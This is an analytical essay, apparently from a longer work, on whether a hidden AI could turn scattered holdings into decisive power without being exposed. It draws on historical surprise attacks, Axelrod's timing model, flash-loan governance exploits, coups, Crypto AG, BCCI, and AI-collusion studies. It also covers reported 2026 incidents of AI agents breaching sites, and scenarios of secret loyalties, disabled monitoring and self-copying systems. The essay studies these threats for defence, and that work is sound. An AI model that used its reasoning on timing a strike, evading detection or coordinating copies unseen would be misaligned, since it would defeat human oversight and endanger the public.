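Kokotajlo's fullest discussion of the conquistadors is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal a commanding position in Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only moderately better technology and strategy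 can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it is divided and knows little about the region.

These men all acted openly. The Aztec emperor Moctezuma received reports of the Spanish soon after they landed and knew which strangers were marching towards him, but there was no united response. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés first and then joined him.

Readers again objected that disease had helped the Spanish, and Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, such as the civil war the Incas had just fought. Afonso's victories don't depend on an epidemic, but he mostly won ports and sea routes, while the large states inland survived.

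These are also successes picked with hindsight. The Spanish conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. The conquests show that known invaders can defeat divided opponents, but not how often they do.

### What happened after the July attack?

OpenAI responded quickly once it understood what its agents had done. It blocked the test on July 20 and by July 25 had stopped all use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It has since expanded the automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning. Staff who can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made this claim,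 and knowing them makes an incident much easier to catch.

The response was limited. In August OpenAI briefly paused training some of its models to add safeguards, and in early September it introduced a new model, Astra. La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán* carries a Reuters report that some OpenAI researchers wanted a wider investigation of such behaviour and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. In late September it disclosed a much broader pause in training and testing with tools for its most capable models.

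Tencent promised tighter network controls and better monitoring, while Alibaba declined to comment, according to *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* in The Indian Express. The Amap agents had continued for four days after the Swarmchasers first published their findings, apart from a break of about eight hours. TechRadar notes that Tencent has not explained why.

Both companies could switch off their agents because they were running them, and neither had a reason to defend them. If a misaligned AI had its own computers, held through 100 firms, no single company could switch it off. Governments would probably have to step in.

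The US government was already discussing safety rules with the leading AI companies in early August. Forlini reports that the proposed framework would have companies submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release, and that the government decided not to publish the details. A review before release would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

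## Can everything be mobilized before anyone can respond?

The first main reply to the consolidation problem is that using the holdings together does expose the principal, but exposure does no harm if the principal has already won. Bostrom's scenario, with its covert and overt phases, has the same form. The reply relies on others taking time to work out what is happening. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and governments facing a hidden AI could need much longer.

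### How fast is fast enough?

Let *W* be the time from the first visible joint act to a decisive result, *I* the time others need to identify the principal, and *R* the time they then need to stop it. Mobilization succeeds if

*W* < *I* + *R*.

*W* is the response window, so the reply amounts to a claim that the window can close before anyone gets through it.

Suppose governments would need nine days to identify the principal behind the 100 firms, and two more to freeze the firms' accounts and switch off their computers. The principal then has 11 days. If all 100 firms act on the same morning and finish within six hours, they are done more than ten days before governments can stop them. If the firms instead spend six months moving their computers to a protected site, governments can stop them more than five months before they finish.

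The fast plan looks much better, but it has to achieve something decisive in six hours. Money and software can move that quickly, but factories and armies can't, so nearly everything the principal needs must be in place beforehand, while it still has to escape notice. Shortening *W* therefore makes premise 1 harder to satisfy. The principal could also far more plausibly wreck things in six hours than take control of them.

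The inequality can overstate how much time the principal has. If defenders can stop an attack without knowing its source, as Hugging Face did, *I* drops out and the principal has to mobilize within *R*.

It can also be too strict. A first blow might destroy the defenders' communications or kill the people who would organise a response, and so make *R* longer. The principal then only has to keep delaying the response until its next blow, rather than win in six hours.

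The principal can surprise its opponents only once. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale, a blogger on AI strategy, separates public capabilities, such as a country's nuclear weapons, from covert ones, which others would neutralize if they knew about them. A public weapon can force opponents to back down without being fired, but a covert one can't deter anybody. Its owner therefore gains nothing from it until the day of the attack, and has to choose that day well.

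### When to use a hidden resource

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) modeled when to use a resource that its use might reveal, such as a cracked code, a spy or a double agent. The owner has to decide whether the present occasion is important enough or whether to save the resource for a better one. Axelrod and Rumen Iliev (2014) later adapted the model to computer attacks in *Timing of cyber conflict*.

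In each period, the owner sees the current stakes. It doesn't know future stakes, but it knows how likely each level is. The resource's stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner uses it now, and its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner leaves it alone. The owner multiplies gains by a discount factor, *w*, for each period it has to wait.

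The owner chooses a threshold and acts whenever the stakes reach it. If *q* is the chance that they do so in a given period, and *G* is the average gain when they do, the resource is worth

*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the stakes are set by the roll of a die. Using the resource always exposes it (*S* = 0), and the owner is perfectly patient (*w* = 1). The formula then simplifies to *V* = *qG*/(1 − *P* + *qP*). If *P* is 0.9 and the owner acts on a 5 or a 6, then *q* is 1/3, *G* is 5.5, and the resource is worth 1.83/0.4, or 4.58. This is the best threshold at that level of persistence, although acting on a 4 or more is nearly as good, at 4.55.

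| Chance of staying hidden each period | Best rule | Value under the best rule | Value of holding out for a 6 | Chance of discovery before a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Act on 2 or more | 3.64 | 1.71 | 71% |
| 0.9 | Act on 5 or more | 4.58 | 4.00 | 33% |
| 0.99 | Act only on a 6 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 5% |

Waiting for the best moment therefore makes sense only if the resource can stay hidden for a long time. An owner with an even chance of being discovered in the next period should take almost any opportunity. So better detection could provoke a hidden AI into acting earlier, though usually at a worse moment and with less to gain.

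Axelrod and Iliev also find that an owner should hold out for higher stakes when very high stakes are possible but rare. If the stakes for the six rolls are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, an owner with a persistence of 0.5 should wait for a roll of 4 or more, whereas before it would have acted on a 2. A principal that cares only about ruling the world has even more skewed stakes, since nearly everything it wants depends on a single outcome. It may have to wait even when waiting is very risky.

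### How long can 100 firms stay hidden?

Holdings spread over many firms are unlikely to stay hidden for long. Suppose that each of the 100 firms has a 99% chance of going undetected for a year, and that investigators who find one can find the rest. The chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole network to have a 99% chance, each firm would need a chance of about 99.99%.

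The principal could keep the firms so separate that investigators who found one learned nothing about the others. It would then lose only about 1% of its holdings each time a firm was discovered. But the fast plan requires the firms to act together at short notice, and strict separation makes that harder.

Software flaws can stay secret for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws within three years. AI systems that search for flaws could make rediscovery much more common, so an attacker who relied on these older figures could greatly overestimate how long a flaw would stay secret. A secretly held firm is probably much less likely to stay hidden than a software flaw, because its employees, suppliers or tax returns might expose it.

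According to a post on a University of Kent blog, users of Axelrod and Iliev's model have to guess some probabilities and measure things nobody can measure, such as the full effect of an attack. That is a good reason not to plan an operation with the model, but it matters less here, because the trade-off between the value of waiting and the risk of discovery doesn't depend on exact numbers. A more important limitation is that Axelrod assumed the owner's decisions don't affect the stakes, while a principal with plans of its own might be able to raise them.

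### Could an AI wait for decades?

In an article for IAI, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes an AI that waits decades before striking. It would spend that time embedding itself in energy grids, finance, health care and supply chains. People would come to depend on it, even for essential decisions, until they could hardly resist.

In Axelrod's terms, an AI that doesn't age might have a *w* close to 1, because a victory in 50 years is worth as much to it as a victory tomorrow. But a long life doesn't raise *P*. A network with a 90% chance of staying hidden each year has only a 4% chance of staying hidden for 30 years, and even at 99% a year the chance is 74%. So Yampolskiy's AI needs to be extraordinarily good at hiding as well as patient.

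An AI might still benefit from waiting if its holdings grow quickly enough. If their value grows by a fraction *g* each year, waiting another year raises the expected value when *P*(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, where *P* is the persistence. The holdings have to grow by more than about 11% a year at a persistence of 0.9, and more than double each year at 0.5. A successful investor can achieve 11% growth, so a fairly well hidden AI could have good reason to wait for some time.

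The reason to wait disappears once the AI is nearly certain to win, because further growth can hardly improve its chances and discovery could still ruin them. Pimpale argues that an actor in this position would have a strong incentive to take its first viable chance, since competitors might catch up. Sotala's point about rival AIs is another reason to act early. The defenders' own AI systems would presumably also improve, so *R* could shrink while the principal waited.

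Yampolskiy's scenario is most convincing where the AI's growing influence is public. If hospitals and power companies openly choose to rely on an AI, it has to hide only its intentions. It doesn't need 100 front entities, and a search for hidden holdings would find nothing.

### A takeover in a single transaction

The closest thing to a real case of *W* = 0 comes from digital finance. Beanstalk was a project on Ethereum, a public network that records payments and runs programs. Beanstalk's token holders voted on changes to the project. According to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), an attacker took control of it at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April 2022.

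The attacker borrowed about $1 billion with a flash loan, which needs no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this bought about 80% of the votes. In one transaction of more than 20 steps, the attacker approved a proposal, moved the project's funds out and repaid the loan. Nobody could see the votes being used in time to resist. The attacker also did not have to hide a large holding, because it existed only during that transaction.

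The attack left one visible trace beforehand, a proposal that was public for a day because Beanstalk's rules required a 24-hour wait. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on organisations of this kind by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), the proposal was presented as a donation to Ukraine. Wango and colleagues add that the code it would run wasn't yet available to review. The defenders therefore had a day's notice of the proposal, but nothing in it showed them that it was an attack.

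Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. For one transaction, the attacker had more votes than everyone else combined, and so had decisive power over Beanstalk. That power ended when the attacker repaid the loan, so the attacker got away with one very large theft but never governed the project. The developers switched off voting and paused the project, then relaunched it that August, according to *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022). They also arranged for people to approve changes, so that a vote could no longer take effect automatically.

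Other projects show how much a longer window helps. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying votes in a nearly abandoned project called Indexed Finance and proposed to take its remaining assets. The proposal had to stay open for voting, so one of the founders had time to call for votes against it, and it narrowly failed. Six days later a second attacker bought more votes. The defenders couldn't win this ballot, but they already had a proposal under way that would have locked the assets forever. The attacker settled for about $10,000.

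Having time to respond doesn't help if nobody is watching, though. At Synthetify, another neglected project, voting lasted seven days. An attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anybody would react. Nobody did, so the attacker submitted a harmful one in October 2023 and took the assets without opposition.

Defenders can also lengthen *W* on purpose. In February 2020 researchers warned the lending project Maker that an attacker could take over its voting system, and that flash loans made this easier. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports that two weeks after their first message, Maker began delaying approved changes by 24 hours. Banks that hold unusually large transfers for a day do much the same. Such delays slow down honest users, but they give defenders time to respond.

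### Pagers in Lebanon and bombers in Russia

Physical attacks can be almost as sudden. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at about the same time, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two waves killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel's prime minister acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation.

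Several news outlets reported, citing unnamed officials, that Israel acted when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the devices. If so, the timing was consistent with Axelrod's model. The devices had become less likely to stay secret for another period, so it made sense to use them at once instead of saving them for a better moment.

The explosions did not defeat Hezbollah, which kept firing rockets at Israel. But they injured many of its members and made the survivors distrust their equipment, which must have slowed its response when Israel began a much larger bombing campaign six days after the first explosions. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, on 27 September. By the ceasefire in late November, Hezbollah was far weaker than it had been in the summer.

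Of the three cases, this one best supports the reply, because surprise made the later attacks more effective. But those attacks came from one of the strongest air forces in the world, which Israel had never needed to hide. A principal whose only forces were front entities would have nothing comparable to follow up with.

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine struck several airbases deep inside Russia in a single large attack with 117 drones on 1 June 2025. Its president said the preparation had taken more than 18 months. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed ten or 11 (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*, 2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed, while drone footage showed up to 23. Janes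 (2025) reports that radar images from 3 June showed four destroyed bombers and a destroyed transport plane at one base.

Ukraine also said it had hit 34% of Russia's aircraft that carry cruise missiles, a figure nobody had independently verified, according to Air Data News' *Ukrainian drone attack on Russia reportedly destroyed a dozen planes, US says*. Even if the figure was right, Russia still had the other two thirds, and within a week it carried out one of the largest air attacks of the war.

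The three attackers had limited aims. The person who robbed Beanstalk wanted money, Israel wanted a weaker enemy, and Ukraine wanted fewer bombers attacking its cities. Their attacks are good evidence that a hidden principal can achieve surprise, even after long preparation, but weaker evidence about how much surprise could accomplish for a principal that aimed at far more and didn't care how many people it killed.

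### How a small group can win a coup

Soldiers who stage a coup try to win everything at once, and they sometimes succeed with very few troops. In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with coup participants in Ghana, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that this is possible because a coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Most officers want to avoid a civil war within the army, so they try to guess which side the others will take and join it.

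Suppose every officer will support the coup if they expect more than half of the others to support it. If they expect only 40% to do so, the coup fails. But if the plotters seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, each officer hears the claim and knows that the others have heard it too. If expectations then rise to 60%, every officer's best choice is to support the coup, and it succeeds, although the plotters have no more troops than before.

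This is a problem for the five-premise argument, which measures a principal's power by what it owns. A successful plotter gains command of an army he doesn't own because others decide that resistance is hopeless. A hidden AI might therefore need much less than decisive power if it could make people believe it had already won. Speed would help, because people would only have to believe the false claim of victory until they had acted on it.

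But officers can usually accept a new government made up of other officers. If people expected an AI to kill them, it would have a much harder time winning them over, however strong it looked.

Uncertainty can also defeat a plot. The senior Soviet officials who tried to seize power in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they nominally commanded overwhelming force. But they left Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, free to denounce them in public. Some units hesitated or changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

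A principal that relied on human helpers would have a similar weakness. An employee who has run a warehouse for years may think the owner is an ordinary investor. On the day of the mobilization, that employee would get a strange order and might hear on the news that an AI is attacking the country. Their years of reliable work don't show that they would obey. A principal that used only machines would avoid this problem, but it would have to get the machines into place without human help.

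### Can the principal test its plan?

The principal can't rehearse the whole mobilization without starting it. Pimpale notes that a new weapon may not work properly outside the laboratory, and a plan that depends on 100 firms doing something for the first time has many more chances to go wrong.

Suppose each firm has a 95% chance of doing its part, independently of the others. If the plan needs all 100 firms, it has only a 0.6% chance of working. If it needs any 90 of them, the chance is about 99%. A sensible principal would therefore include more firms than the plan needs.

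Spare firms don't help if one fault stops every firm at once, which can happen when all 100 rely on the same AI model or receive their orders through the same channel. If such a fault has a 10% chance of occurring, the plan's chance of success is at most 90%, however many spare firms the principal has. The principal could give the firms different models and channels, but it would then have more systems to test and more ways to be found.

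The Beanstalk attacker had a great advantage because, as Wango and colleagues explain, the network cancels a whole flash-loan transaction if any step fails. A failed attempt therefore leaves the money where it was. In the physical world, if a plan to mobilize 100 firms stops halfway, 50 are exposed and the other 50 are idle.

An attacker can sometimes rehearse part of an attack. The attacker at Synthetify tested the voters' attention for two months before doing any harm, and *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* simulated an attack on Maker using a copy of the network's records. A hidden AI could likewise practise against copies of common software. It could also run small tests on its opponents, such as moving money in unusual ways to see whether a bank asks questions. But it can't practise on a copy of the world's governments, so it would learn how they react to a real attack only by making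 one.

### Would anyone notice the preparations?

If defenders recognise the preparations a time *L* before the first joint act, the principal needs *L* + *W* < *I* + *R*. In the earlier example, *I* + *R* was 11 days, so two weeks' warning would defeat even the six-hour plan.

Such preparations are hard to recognise. Beanstalk's voters and OpenAI's staff both had evidence in advance but underestimated it. *L* starts only when someone with the power to act understands what the preparations mean, so it can be zero even if they were public for months.

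Experience can also mislead defenders. Axelrod warned that leaders may become overconfident in their predictions about an opponent just when the stakes get large. An opponent that is saving its best resource for an important occasion will behave predictably on unimportant ones. Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about computer security, where an attacker may already have a way in and be waiting for a reason to use it. A long record of small, manageable AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence of what a patient principal could do.

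### Could the defenders recover?

Defenders who survive a surprise often recover faster than the attacker hoped. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant after avoiding detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev report that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and estimate that the attack delayed its nuclear programme by about six months. In 2012 an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 30,000 computers, which the company cleaned up within four days.

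Defenders can recover by adapting. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics, during a dispute with Japan. It got what it wanted within three days, but Japan and others then invested in mines elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded in 2014 that China had lost the ability to coerce others in this way, which proved too optimistic when new Chinese export controls disrupted carmakers in several countries in 2025. Defenders may know about a weakness and still find it too expensive to fix.

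Killing leaders doesn't always end resistance either. The opening US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials, according to Gulf News' *US lost 42 aircraft in Iran war during Operation Epic Fury*. Iran kept fighting, and by early May its strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at US military sites, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

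Sometimes defenders can reverse even a completed attack. In 2016 someone took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how most of the network's users then agreed to adopt a changed version of its records that undid the theft. The defenders could do this, even though the program's rules had allowed the theft, because they controlled the rules. *W* therefore has to run until a result is irreversible, which may be much later than when the attack first looks complete.

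Supporters of the reply can say that a superintelligent AI would aim for something irreversible from the start, such as killing everyone. But that would leave nobody to run the power stations unless the AI had already built machines to do so, and those machines would be hard to hide.

The principal may also be able to recover. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington in which former officials and AI experts played out a crisis. The AI went rogue openly, and the players agreed to shut it down internationally, but this took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would eventually beat them. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them fight it. The result reflects the players' judgement in a game, so it isn't evidence that events would go this way. But it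 does show a gap in premise 5, because a mobilization can be stopped without removing the principal.

An AI that expected to survive exposure would have less reason to wait for the perfect moment. In the die example with a persistence of 0.9, an owner that loses everything by acting should wait for a 5 or higher. If it has a 45% chance of getting to try again after acting, it should act on a 4 or higher, and its expected total gain rises from 4.58 to 7.69. A principal with hidden copies of itself could risk a mobilization that would probably fail, but one that depended entirely on its 100 firms could not.

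## Can control be exercised without ever being consolidated?

The second main reply to the consolidation problem is that premise 3 is false, because the principal never needs to mobilize everything at once and risk most of what it has on a single day. Each holding can benefit the principal where it is, year after year, and nobody ever sees the holdings used together.

People defend this reply with examples ranging from spies who secretly owned a company to a society that slowly hands its decisions to machines. Some of these are counterexamples to premise 3, but others challenge a different premise.

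### The spies who owned Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG made encryption machines. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly became its joint owners and began rigging the machines so they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought them, as Nehring reports in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). A law firm in Liechtenstein registered the ownership, and even the employees didn't know who owned the company.

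The owners learned a great deal. During the Falklands War, the two agencies passed Argentine messages to Britain. In 1986 President Reagan said he had irrefutable proof that Libya was behind the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. That proof came from messages intercepted from a Libyan embassy. The Vatican used the machines too, which is how officials knew, when the United States invaded Panama in 1989, that the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy.

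None of this required joint action. The agencies could read Libya's messages one year and Argentina's another, and each customer added to what they knew. Premise 3 fails for information, which behaves like money in this respect.

The full story also stayed secret until February 2020, 50 years after the purchase. By then the BND had sold its half to the CIA, in 1993, and the CIA had dissolved the company, in 2018. The leak came from the owners' own records. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, the Americans wrote a history of the operation after 2000 and apparently gave the Germans a copy around 2005. The German copy later reached journalists.

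Using the information carried some risk, because a president who disclosed what an embassy had said would also reveal that someone was reading its messages. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for espionage and held him for almost a year, although he was innocent. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it.

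Another part of the Swiss government, its foreign intelligence service, had already learned of the ownership in autumn 1993. It began collecting technical details so that it could break the machines' codes itself, and later got these details with American consent. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the committee's findings, says that only the service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew. No defence minister learned of the ownership until 2019.

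This counts against premise 5, which assumes that others will resist a principal once they find it. The Swiss service found one and asked for a share instead. A hidden AI might likewise be able to keep its first discoverer quiet by offering a share, at least if the discoverer thinks the AI only wants to spy on somebody else.

But the owners of Crypto AG could only get information from their customers, not give them orders. They could turn the information into power because they worked for governments that already had diplomats and armies. Knowing where Noriega was hiding mattered because American troops were in Panama to surround him. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so even the information had large gaps. An AI that owned such a company could plan a later bid for power much better, but it would still have to make the bid.

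### BCCI's hidden American bank

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) wanted more than information from its hidden holdings. It operated in more than 69 countries before regulators began closing it down in July 1991. *Foreign Bank: Initial Assessment of Certain BCCI Activities in the U.S.* (1992), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, says BCCI had secretly acquired more than 25% of the parent company of First American, a group of seven banks in six states and Washington, DC.

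A company that wanted 25% of an American bank needed permission from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to the Federal Reserve's charges, BCCI expected a refusal, so it used nominees, people who held the shares in their own names on its behalf. It lent them the money to buy the shares. Under side agreements, the nominees didn't have to repay the loans, and BCCI could sell the shares and keep the profits. The nominees received fees in return.

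The nominees bought First American in 1982, and the arrangement stayed out of public view for about nine years. The loans began to expose it, because an investor who borrows heavily to buy shares and repays nothing leaves a bad loan in the lender's accounts. BCCI's auditor raised concerns about these loans in its 1988 audit. In November 1990 the auditor gained access to files in Abu Dhabi that contained evidence of the nominee agreements. The Federal Reserve announced charges the following July.

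The CIA and the Federal Reserve could have acted sooner. A Senate report criticized the CIA for failing to notify the proper authorities after it discovered the secret purchase in the mid-1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the Senate's report, BCCI's mistakes during the takeover had also given the Federal Reserve obvious warnings.

How much control BCCI had is less clear. Members of First American's board told Congress that BCCI did not control the bank's decisions, but their questioners were sceptical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First American Board Members Deny They Knew of Bank Ties to BCCI*. In special examinations, bank regulators found no evidence that BCCI had influenced First American's operations to the bank's detriment. However, GAO notes that it did not review a separate Federal Reserve investigation into how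 BCCI may have tried to gain influence.

The Senate's investigators found much more involvement, at least in New York. *BCCI in the United States, Part Two* describes how BCCI placed two of its long-standing officials in First American's New York bank, chose the bank's offices and negotiated for branches on its behalf. BCCI also sent First American the customers it couldn't legally serve, such as Americans who wanted to deposit money. Starting in 1985, managers from BCCI, First American's New York bank and a bank in Georgia met to plan their marketing together.

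BCCI had less success in and around Washington, where First American's chairman, the former defence secretary Clark Clifford, and his law partner Robert Altman were in charge. When BCCI officials pushed too hard, the two men complained to BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, who usually restrained his own staff. Abedi also kept the two sides apart, meeting Clifford and Altman without other BCCI officials in the room so that he could deny the connection to regulators. (Both men said that BCCI had deceived them, and a New York jury acquitted Altman in 1993.)

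So BCCI had access to the whole group but something close to command over only one part of it. Where it gave orders, it left memos and witnesses that investigators later used against it. *BCCI in the United States* says that BCCI also wanted to integrate its American banks, but that limits on interstate banking slowed it down. The case is therefore weak support for never consolidating, since BCCI's managers clearly thought that separate banks were worth less than integrated ones.

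### Can copies of one model act together without contact?

Abedi had to meet people and give instructions, but an AI whose firms all run on copies of the same model might not. Two copies that receive the same information will tend to reason in the same way, so each can work out what the other will do without asking. If this works well enough, the principal's 100 firms could act together without any messages for an investigator to find.

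Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that software can learn to cooperate without exchanging messages. They had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and could see what both had charged in the previous round. Neither was told to cooperate or told how the market worked.

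After an average of about 850,000 rounds, the programs settled on high prices. In the main experiment they made about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If competition would earn the firms $100 and a cartel $150, they earned about $142. They had also learned to defend the high price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. With three firms, their share of the extra profit fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

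The result depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices were much closer to competitive levels if the programs also learned from the prices they could have charged but didn't. But there is some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations had adopted it from changes in how stations set prices.

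Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices, telling them to seek long-run profit but not mentioning collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose, and the agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

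These experiments don't show that copies could coordinate a takeover. The programs could see each other's prices in every round, which is a form of contact, and they had many chances to correct mistakes. Firms that have to act on the same day without contact get one chance. The plan that needed any 90 of the 100 firms was nearly sure to work when each firm had a 95% chance of doing its part. If each copy has only a 60% chance of picking the most obvious day, about 60 firms will act that day, and the plan will almost always fail. A 95% chance would be hard to reach, because copies in different firms would have read different documents and dealt with different people.

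*Subversion Strategy Eval* (Mallen, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a more direct test of whether models could get around safety measures when separate instances had no shared memory. The models did especially badly when they had to coordinate with other instances without communicating. Newer models may well do better, although OpenAI's agents relied on message boards to cooperate in 2026.

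Even perfect coordination of this kind wouldn't refute premise 3, because the firms would still be acting together. It would weaken premise 4 by removing the messages that might prove a connection. An investigator would have only parallel conduct as evidence, which antitrust courts treat as insufficient by itself. But defenders who suspected the model could switch it off everywhere without working out which firms were guilty.

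### What if nobody is in charge?

In two well-known accounts, humans lose control without any principal hiding behind the scenes.

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* begins with systems that get better at pursuing whatever people can measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make customers say they are satisfied than to help them. As these systems come to run companies and public services, the figures keep improving while people understand less and less what is going on, until they can no longer control where things are heading. No one plans this, and no one takes over at any single moment.

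*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, explains why institutions might stop serving people even if nobody wants them to. A government funded by income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably willing to work. If AI does the work and most of the revenue comes from AI companies, the government loses much less by neglecting its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Companies also need human workers less, and machines may come to make most culture, partly for other machines. Each change makes the others harder to resist. A company that kept its human staff out of principle would lose business to one that didn't.

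Critics can object that people would still own the AIs and have the vote. If an AI does what its owner wants, the owner can ask it whether they are losing influence and what to do about it. Kulveit argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that objections of this sort tend to move the hard part of the problem somewhere else instead of solving it. A loyal AI adviser doesn't help much if every adviser correctly tells its owner that whoever slows down first will lose. But people have solved some problems with this structure, for example by limiting working hours for everyone at once, so it is too early to say they couldn't solve this one.

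If these accounts are right, the five-premise argument is not reassuring, because there is nobody to expose. But the accounts don't refute it, because the argument is about a party that wants power and has to turn its holdings into power, and here no such party exists. People could be harmed just as much without one, but that wouldn't show that such a party can gain power without being exposed.

The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to the consolidation problem. In it, some AI systems do seek influence, and they behave well because good behaviour is rewarded. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack puts them in unfamiliar conditions. Some stop cooperating, which worsens the disruption and leads others to do the same. Because the shock is a common cause, nobody has to send an order, and there is no hidden commander for investigators to find.

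That would be a mobilization without a principal. It could be catastrophic, but it might not leave anyone in control, because systems that each sought their own influence would have to deal with one another as well as with people.

### Taking over from inside a company

A principal can also avoid suspicion by working inside an organisation where joint action is normal. For example, 100 departments of one company can all follow one person's instructions without raising the suspicion that 100 unrelated firms would raise by doing the same.

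AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional case of this kind. By the summer of 2027, AI systems do most of the research at a company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive, who fears that the government will push him aside, has access to a version of the AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. On the pretext of a secret investigation into spies, he gets a few compliant employees to grant him extra permissions. He then has the AI switch off some of the monitoring and retrain OpenBrain's systems to serve him while appearing to follow the official rules.

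From then on, each generation of systems trains the next and passes on the loyalty. The government sets up an oversight committee, which takes advice from the same AI. The government then closes the rival American projects and gives their computers to OpenBrain. The heads of the rival companies are suspicious and have their own AIs audit OpenBrain's, but those AIs are weaker and find nothing. OpenBrain's AI later writes politicians' speeches, influences what people see online and puts hidden flaws in the army's autonomous weapons. The chief never uses these flaws. He ends up holding the real power while an elected president holds the office.

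Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls such hidden allegiances secret loyalties and explains why they could spread widely. A human conspirator has to recruit people one at a time, and any of them may talk, whereas an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. AI Futures Project mentions an experiment in which one model passed some of its preferences to another through seemingly unrelated training data, but only when both had the same base model.

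The principal in these stories is a human, but it could be the AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a system that a company uses to improve its own AI. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more work and wider permissions. It uses these to hide copies of itself, gain control of data centres and quietly undermine research that might expose it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be running throughout the company, and the developers might find it extremely difficult or impossible to regain control. AI Futures Project acknowledges that outsiders could not tell whether a chief controls a loyal AI or the AI is using the chief.

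These scenarios can show only that a path is conceivable. The AI Futures scenario also assumes a lot: that developers can give AIs the goals they choose, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, and that one company is well ahead of the rest. Members of the project put the chance that a company chief uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, provided AI itself doesn't take over first.

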